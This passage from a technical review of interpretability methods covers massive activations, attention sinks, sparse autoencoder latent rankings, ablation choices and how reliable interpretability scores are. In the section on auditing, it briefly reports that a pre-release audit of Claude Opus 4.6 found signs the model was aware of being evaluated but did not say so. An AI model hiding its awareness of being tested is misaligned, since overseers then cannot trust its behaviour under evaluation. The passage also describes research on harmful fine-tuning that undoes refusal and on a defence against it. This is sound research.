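The top latents in the corrected rankings are also easier to describe, at least in the affected models. Delisle and Tan computed automated interpretability scores for the top 100 latents, defined as the probability that the judging model ranks an active context above an inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5. With bypass, the score rose from 0.47 to 0.73 in GPT-2 and from 0.55 to 0.73 in Pythia-1.4B, close to the score of randomly chosen latents. When the describing model and the judging model swapped roles, the gains were only 0.05 and 0.07. The gain in GPT-2 disappeared when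 the inactive contexts were ones that activated a similar latent.

In Llama-3.1-8B the score fell from 0.84 to 0.74, and in Gemma-2-2B from 0.80 to 0.76. Llama's tiles activate almost only on the first token, which probably makes them easy to describe. A tile can therefore score high on automated interpretability even though it is an accident of one training run.

Delisle and Tan trained a linear classifier for each task on the 20 latents that carried the most information about it. Bypass changed the average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. This is unsurprising, because few latents chosen this way are likely to be tiles.

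Steering improved modestly, from a success rate of zero. The test edited five latents from the top 50 to change a model's preference between "is" and "are". An edit counted as a success if it worked when the subject's number changed but not when only another noun's did. With the original ranking, no edit succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. Post-hoc exclusion raised their success rates to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, and bypass raised them to 7.1%, 37.5% and 2.0%. In Gemma-2-2B, about 65% of edits succeeded with any of the rankings. On a second task, which requires picking the right name, success stayed below 4% in every model except GPT-2.

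### How far the findings reach

The Gemma 2 models have the problem when one ranks latents by another common measure, activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss, but not when one ranks them by zero ablation. By the gradient measure, only 16.0% of Gemma-2-9B's top 50 latents recur, compared with 58.1% of its whole dictionary. A PC1 share of 70% may therefore be enough to distort some rankings.

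The effect also depends on the layer. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for 11% of the variance, 96% of the top 50 latents recur without correction. In the vision model DINOv2-base, registers reduce PC1's share from 96.2% to about 4% and nearly close the gap between total and content FVU. PC1 bypass helps less in this model. It lowers the content error by only 3%, and the share of all latents that recur falls from 28.8% to 16.6%.

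The SAEs in these experiments are small, with four latents per activation dimension, and were trained on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Paulo and Belrose, by contrast, trained on 8 billion tokens and found that longer training makes latents more reproducible. Delisle and Tan's paper is a recent preprint, and the figures on tiles come from one team. These limitations do not affect the FVU formula, which holds for any SAE that reproduces PC1 accurately.

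### What released SAEs leave out

Developers of large public SAEs had encountered these extreme values before and mostly keep them out of the training data. Delisle and Tan report that Gemma Scope and Llama Scope (a similar set for Llama-3.1-8B) exclude the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, which removes the first token for Gemma and Llama models. The median ratio of content FVU to total FVU is then between 1.02 and 1.05, although it reaches 1.56 in a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma Scope 2, which covers the newer Gemma 3 models, the median is 2.1. Excluding the special tokens may not be enough there because, as Owen and colleagues found in Gemma-3-4B, massive activations also occur on words inside the text.

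OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 keep the first token but rescale every vector to the same length, so a spike token counts no more than any other. For the same SAE, the ratio is 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones. Rescaling let Gao and colleagues find a latent for the first token. Its drawback is that a small relative error on a very long vector becomes a large error when the original length is restored. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B this way, the content error on the original activations rose from 32% to 47%.

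*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs from the developers of the Qwen models, drops activations with extremely large norms. These activations occur most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on the first token, but the paper does not give the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on Qwen3-8B. In the early and middle layers, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of the activations and reduced the ratio from 92–220 to about 1.03.

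Filtered SAEs can be misleading when applied to whole texts. In a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, a filtered SAE leaves 33% of the variance unexplained on the kind of tokens it was trained for. Including the extreme tokens lowers this to 23%, but the error outside PC1 is then about 20 times the content variance. On those tokens, the SAE gets the size of PC1 roughly right and nearly everything else wrong. Running a model on such a reconstruction can substantially increase its loss. When Delisle and Tan trained a filtered SAE for GPT-2 and used it on every token, the loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for an unfiltered one. Steering avoids this problem when it only adds a latent's direction to the model's own state, as in *Qwen-Scope*.

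If spike tokens only supply constants, leaving them out of SAE training loses little. The evidence for this is good in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, where the average PC1 value at each position works as well as the real one. It is weaker in models such as Qwen-2.5-7B, whose later spikes depend on the text. An SAE trained without these tokens can't show whether a spike on a period marks the end of a sentence for later layers, or whether different spike tokens supply different constants, as Chen and colleagues propose. A researcher also can't discover this gap by reading through the latents, because none of them was trained to represent the tokens that receive most of the model's attention. PC1 bypass keeps the spike tokens in the training data and removes only one direction, so its latents could still describe what else those tokens contain.

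## What follows for ranking components by how meaningful they look

Researchers often study only the parts of a model that match a readable concept. LLaMA2-7B's performance collapses without four values that match no concept, so this approach can miss parts the model depends on. How much this matters depends on how often important parts match no readable concept, and on whether explaining the model requires those parts.

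Selecting components by meaning does not reliably exclude these ones either. A massive activation can score well with the description "fires on the first token", which leaves out that later layers rely on it.

### Readable latents in random networks

A high interpretability score should at least show that training put something meaningful into the model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the finished models and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training, and others had random weights drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared.

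They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model describe them. They then gave the model texts with highlighted tokens and had it classify whether each latent was active on those tokens. The score is the probability that it ranks a correct highlight above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The gap was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M, where the random networks scored lower.

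A random network's predictions are very poor whatever one removes, so none of its readable latents can be important for good performance. The latents are probably readable because the text itself is readable. If a random network gives the word "harbour" a consistent vector, an SAE can learn a latent for it, and one can predict from a short description where that latent is active. The control removes this consistency, which would explain why its scores fall to chance.

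Heap's team also measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. Latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in the trained models, but stayed tied to one or a few in the random networks. Trained models therefore contain something that random ones lack, but the average score does not reflect it. The team recommends using random networks as a routine baseline. Their result concerns averages, so it does not show that any particular latent in a trained model is meaningless.

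### Selectivity and effect

A more direct test compares how clear-cut a latent looks with how much removing it changes the output. Munigety (2026) ran this test on GPT-2 small in *From Correlation to Cause*. The model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, the same task Li and Janson used in their ablation tests. An SAE trained on 2,000 similar prompts had latents that were active mainly when one particular name was correct. Munigety measured selectivity as a latent's average activation when its name was correct, divided by its average activation when that name was the wrong answer. The effect was the drop in the correct name's logit lead over the wrong one when the latent was removed.

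| Name | Selectivity | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
| Adam | 80.2 | 0.52 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
| James | 14.2 | 0.64 |
| Carol | 13.9 | 0.60 |
| David | 11.3 | 0.56 |
| Tom | 10.4 | 1.01 |
| Mary | 8.8 | 0.97 |
| Dan | 5.3 | 0.41 |

The correlation is −0.56, and Munigety concludes from this that ranking latents by selectivity may promote the wrong ones. But with only ten latents, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Without Sid's and Eve's latents, the correlation shrinks to −0.24. Munigety also writes that the three most selective latents have the three smallest effects, but Dan's latent, the least selective of all, has a smaller effect than Adam's.

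The selectivity ratio is also a poor measure of how much a latent contributes. All these latents were strongly active when their name was the right answer. A latent with a ratio of 321 differs from one with a ratio of 10 mostly in how close to zero it is when the name is wrong, which has little to do with how much it adds when the name is right.

Munigety also removed 15 such latents at once. The right name's average lead fell only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still ranked the right name higher on 98.4% of prompts. This is limited evidence of redundancy, because each prompt contains only two names and most of the 15 latents had little to contribute to any one prompt. The study shows that a latent can be extremely selective and still have a modest effect, but it is too small to show that selective latents generally matter less.

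Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, ran a much larger comparison, but of whole SAEs rather than single latents. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and gave each SAE an automated interpretability score and a steering score. For the steering score, a language model judged whether adding a latent's direction made the text express the intended concept while staying fluent and following the instructions.

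The rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.30, meaning that the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest (0.54) among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token and absent among those with several hundred.

Selecting the latents in each SAE that most changed the model's confidence in its next token improved steering by 52.5% over the best earlier selection rule, and the correlation with interpretability vanished. However, according to the paper's outline of the method, this second correlation uses the gain from the new selection rather than the final steering score. An SAE that already steered well may have had less to gain.

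Other work has found that latents chosen by correlation can have small effects. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) examined 300 latents that were often active and correlated with whether a model's answer was right. Removing them one at a time changed the calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) by an average of 0.0125 percentage points.

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) compared selected latents with random active ones on multiple-choice questions. Stronger steering with the selected latents shifted the answers more on average. But the shift grew steadily with strength in only 51.8% of the 8,256 latent-question pairs, compared with 46.6% for the random latents.

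These studies suggest that readability is at best a weak guide to causal effect, but not that readable latents are generally useless. The largest comparison found a positive relation between readability and causal effect.

### How reliable the scores are

Noise in the scores could explain part of the weak correlation, because measurement error pulls correlations towards zero. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the measures in SAEBench, including the automated interpretability score. Over five runs on the same SAE, this score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. If two SAEs are each scored once, their scores must differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. Random noise is a minor problem for this score when SAEs differ substantially.

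Similar SAEs are harder to tell apart. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each and computed 34 measures. Only seven reliably distinguished the variants, and automated interpretability was not among them. On several others, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

Low noise also doesn't show that a score measures the right thing. Chanin built artificial activations from known directions and checked whether SAEs that recovered those directions scored higher. Automated interpretability scores couldn't be checked this way, because artificial directions have no meaning for a description to express.

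Of the measures Chanin tested, the two that set latents to zero and check the effect on a classifier performed worst. In some settings, their scores fell as the SAE trained for longer, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. A benchmark can therefore be unreliable even if it includes an ablation.

### What sparse autoencoders leave over

Researchers can rank an SAE's latents only after the SAE has already left part of the activation out. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this remainder, the difference between an activation $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat x$, in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear map $B$ to predict it from the original activation:

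$$x - \hat x = Bx + n(x)$$

The linear part, $Bx$, accounts for about half of the error. It shrinks as dictionaries grow, so it probably contains directions that a larger SAE would learn. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part, $n(x)$, stays a roughly constant share of the variance as dictionaries grow, provided the number of active latents is fixed. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed its input less accurately than one trained on the linear part, and its latents were less interpretable.

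The model nonetheless uses what is in both parts, or at least performs worse without it. Leaving out either part raised the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. A slower method of choosing the active latents reduced the nonlinear part only slightly, so a poor encoder is not the main cause of that part.

This remainder varies from token to token, affects the loss and is hard to describe. It doesn't include the massive activation on the first token, because Engels and colleagues used only tokens after position 200, or a constant shared by all tokens, because an SAE can store that in its bias. Leaving it out therefore can't be justified on the grounds that unreadable parts are constant.

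### The case for selecting by meaning

Where a part really is constant, there is a good argument for leaving it out. In the earlier example $y = wx + b$, the difference between the outputs for two inputs is

$$y_1 - y_2 = w(x_1 - x_2)$$

and $b$ has cancelled. If a researcher wants to know why a model refuses one request and answers another, a value that is the same in both cannot be the reason. The mean ablation in LLaMA2-7B gives this argument experimental support. Its four massive activations can stay at their averages while a researcher studies everything else.

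People who audit models also need concepts. A list of the weights whose removal does the most damage does not show whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Munigety describes work by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who trained language models to translate activations into text. In audits of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they used this method to find signs that the model was aware of being evaluated but had not said so. The translations also contain false claims about the text the model was processing, so auditors cannot accept every concept that appears in them.

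A latent can be useful for monitoring even if removing it changes little, because it only has to be active at the right time. Munigety used each name latent to detect whether the model was about to choose that name, and every one separated the test cases perfectly. The test was easy, since the negative prompts didn't contain the name. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the average effect of removing a latent fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits, but detection remained perfect.

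### Where the constant comes back in

A constant cancels out of a comparison only if the network adds it. In attention, a sink's constant key competes with the other tokens for weight. Suppose that a head's sink has a value vector of zero and receives a share $p$ of the attention, and let $u$ be the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. The head's output is

$$o = (1-p)\,u$$

If $p$ is 0.9 in one text and 0.2 in another, the same $u$ contributes eight times as much in the second. The sink's key is identical in both texts, but an explanation of the difference has to include it because $p$ depends on how well the query matches that key. We can fix the constant once, as the defence proposes, but it has to stay in the calculation.

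These constants also affect tests of circuits. A circuit is a set of components thought to carry out a task, and researchers often test it by replacing everything outside it. Replacing the rest with zeros (zero ablation) also removes the massive activations, so the circuit may fail regardless of what it contains. Using averages instead (mean ablation) keeps the constants in place, so the circuit may appear to work on its own when it depends on them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeated its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation for this kind of reason. Dominant dimensions can also distort similarity measures without being noticed, as they do with cosine similarity in BERT.

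Sinks may matter for safety as well. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, studied harmful fine-tuning, in which a customer's training data undoes a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. For each attention head $h$, they measured the average attention on the sink in two sets of texts. One set pairs harmful requests with harmful answers, and the other pairs them with refusals. The difference is the head's sink divergence:

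$$d_h = \alpha_h(\text{harmful answers}) - \alpha_h(\text{refusals})$$

About half of the heads had a positive $d_h$. Under one existing defence, the number of these heads rose from 553 to 580 as the share of harmful training data rose from zero to half. Liu's team then penalised positive values of $d_h$ during fine-tuning. They report that this improved defence by 5.90%, 11.25% and 9.55% on three tests of harmful behaviour, with comparable accuracy on the customer's own task.

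If attending to the sink makes a head idle, a head with a positive $d_h$ is more idle on harmful answers than on refusals. The sink itself need not contain anything about harm, because the difference is in how much other tokens attend to it. A method that discards the sink as meaningless would miss this difference.

The evidence that these heads cause harmful behaviour is less clear. Harmful answers and refusals differ in length and wording, which could also affect attention to the sink. Liu and colleagues conclude that disabling heads with a positive $d_h$ makes the model less harmful, but one sentence in their description of the experiment gives the opposite direction. Their penalty also adds harmful and safe examples to fine-tuning. Penalizing a different property of the same heads on the same examples would show whether the penalty's effect depends on the sink.

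### Why ranking by damage is no cure

One could ignore meaning and rank parts by how much damage their removal does. The result would then depend heavily on the replacement value. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the usual replacements on a common scale. They gave four models true statements and false ones that differed in a single attribute, and asked for a verdict. If a neuron has the value $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, replacing it with $v$ amounts to a dose of

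$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}, \qquad m = \frac{a+a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, and −1 gives it the partner's value. At 0, its value is halfway between the two, so it no longer distinguishes the statements.

Suppose one neuron is 2 on the true statement and −2 on the false one. If a dose of 1 gives a neuron its value on the true statement and a dose of −1 its value on the false one, setting this neuron to zero is a dose of 0, which removes exactly the information about truth. A second neuron is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The difference is the same, but zero is now a dose of −2, well past the neuron's value on the false statement. For a massive activation of 2,560 in one text and 2,550 in the other, zero is a dose of −511. Ranking by zero ablation could easily put the massive activation first, although it hardly distinguishes the texts.

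*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) shows how such offsets affect ablation results in real models. It compared the drops in grammatical accuracy after zero ablation with those after mean ablation. In five models whose average activations were close to zero, the two sets of drops correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where the averages often differ from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

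Ablation can also understate importance. When researchers remove an important component, later ones often seem to compensate, which is known as self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues found that later components mostly do not switch on in response. Their contribution $E_r$ to the right verdict changes roughly in a straight line with the dose given to the earlier neuron:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

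If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component opposes the earlier neuron even in the intact model. Removing the neuron's signal also removes this opposition, so the total damage is smaller than the neuron's own contribution. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these slopes were negative. The proportion may differ elsewhere, because the team had selected components by meaning, choosing those whose output weights favoured or suppressed words for "true" and "false".

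Backups cause a similar problem. According to *Many Are My Names* (2026), removing one latent understates its role if several latents share the same representation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore measures what a head contributes after other heads have been removed. In its test on GPT-2 small, the usual ranking by single ablation scored between 0.603 (zero ablation) and 0.753 (mean ablation), while the paper's own ranking stayed stable. Delisle and Tan found that ranking SAE latents by the damage their removal causes also favours latents that merely cancel one another.

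### Checks that separate constants from content

#### Three replacements instead of one

Zero, mean and resample ablation together show more than any of them alone. Resample ablation replaces a part's value with its value from another text. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output into an average and a variation around it. Suppose the average is $\mu$, the variance is $\sigma^2$, and the model's output changes in direct proportion to the part. The average squared change in the output is then proportional to

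$$\underbrace{\mu^2+\sigma^2}_{\text{zero}}, \qquad \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{mean}}, \qquad \underbrace{2\sigma^2}_{\text{resample}}$$

Resampling gives twice the figure for mean ablation because both the original and the replacement vary.

| Part | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant of 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Average 0, standard deviation 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Average 100, standard deviation 2 | 10,004 | 4 | 8 |

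Zero ablation barely distinguishes the constant in the first row from the part in the last row, which also carries information. The other two ablations distinguish them clearly. Real networks are not linear, so these figures are only a guide. When resampling a massive activation, the replacement must come from a token that also has one. Otherwise, resampling would remove the spike instead of testing whether its exact value matters.

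Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, applied a similar comparison to whole attention and feed-forward blocks. At the last token of a prompt, they replaced a block's output either with zero or with its output from another prompt of similar difficulty. They divided the average squared change by twice the normal variance of the model's answer score, and subtracted the result for zero from the result for the swap:

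$$\delta = \frac{\text{change from swap} - \text{change from zero}}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

$\delta$ is positive when wrong content does more harm than no content, and negative when the reverse is true. When it is positive, the block seems to carry information the task needs.

On factual questions in GPT-2 small, three standard importance measures ranked the first feed-forward block between 9th and 13th of 24 blocks, while the swap test ranked it first. In one example, the model correctly completed "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". Replacing the block's output with its output on a prompt about where the Cologne Carnival takes place moved "Yahoo" from the model's top prediction to its 95th.

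Guo, Du and Chen then varied what the two prompts had in common. Swapping between prompts with different subjects and relations gave an index of 0.214. The index fell to 0.081 when both prompts asked about the same relation, such as who owns something, but only to 0.172 when they shared just the subject. The block therefore mainly carries information about the type of question. These swaps are more informative than an importance score because they show both that the content matters and what kind of content it is.

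In the linear example, $\delta$ is positive only if $\sigma^2$ is larger than $\mu^2$. A part with a large constant and a small but useful signal would get a negative $\delta$, as in the last row of the table. A part with a negative $\delta$ can therefore still carry a useful signal, so one should also look at the damage from the swap alone.

Small effects need the same caution. *Thinking Sparks!* found that mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) first measured a steering effect of exactly zero in a toy model because the code pushed a latent in the wrong direction, into a range where the output was cut off. Steering in both directions guards against this error.

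#### Scores with and without the dominant direction

Researchers can easily report variance explained, similarity and ablation rankings twice, once for the full activation and once without PC1, which stays in the model as in Delisle and Tan's bypass. If the two figures agree, the dominant direction does not affect the result. A gap as large as the one for variance explained in Qwen-2.5-7B means that the full-activation figure is misleading on its own. For automated interpretability scores, the random networks of Heap and colleagues are another useful comparison.

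#### Constants as named mechanisms

An account of LLaMA2-7B could cover its massive activations in a single entry of a few lines. The entry would describe which blocks write and remove them, their role in attention, and the tests in which the model worked as well with their average values as with the real ones. Explanations of individual behaviours could then refer to the entry wherever a head's output depends on the sink.

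The entry describes what the part does, because an entry limited to what it represents would be blank. The same approach works for parts that do vary. For example, "lowers confidence in every prediction" describes an entropy neuron well, even though the texts that activate it and the words it promotes may have no obvious theme.

#### Claims that match the evidence

The conclusions each check supports depend on the kind of evidence it gives. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim, which apply to the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B as follows.

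| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The values are nearly the same in every text | Measurements on many texts |
| Intervention | Zeroing the values raises the loss on these texts, and fixing them at their means does not | Ablations |
| Counterfactual | Without the values, the model would have answered this prompt differently | The same prompt with the values changed, and a statement of what else stays fixed |

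An automated interpretability score measures how well a description predicts when a component is active. It does not show that the component does what the description suggests. Ablation shows the effect of replacing the component's activity, but only for the chosen replacement and the tested texts. It does not show that the component is the only one that could perform its function.

Counterfactual claims are easier to test in a neural network than in most other systems, because researchers can run the same prompt again. They still have to decide what to hold fixed. The measured effect of an entropy neuron depends on whether they freeze the final normalization, so they have to report that choice with any claim about what the neuron caused.

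Joshi's team also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supports. They attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. The term "semantically empty" is similarly ambiguous, so readers could read too much into it as well.

Joshi and colleagues compare such cases to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, although one is magnetized and only a magnet reveals the difference. Mean ablation on ordinary text might likewise miss information that a model uses only in rare situations. Anyone who claims that a component carries no information should therefore state which test, texts and replacement values they used.
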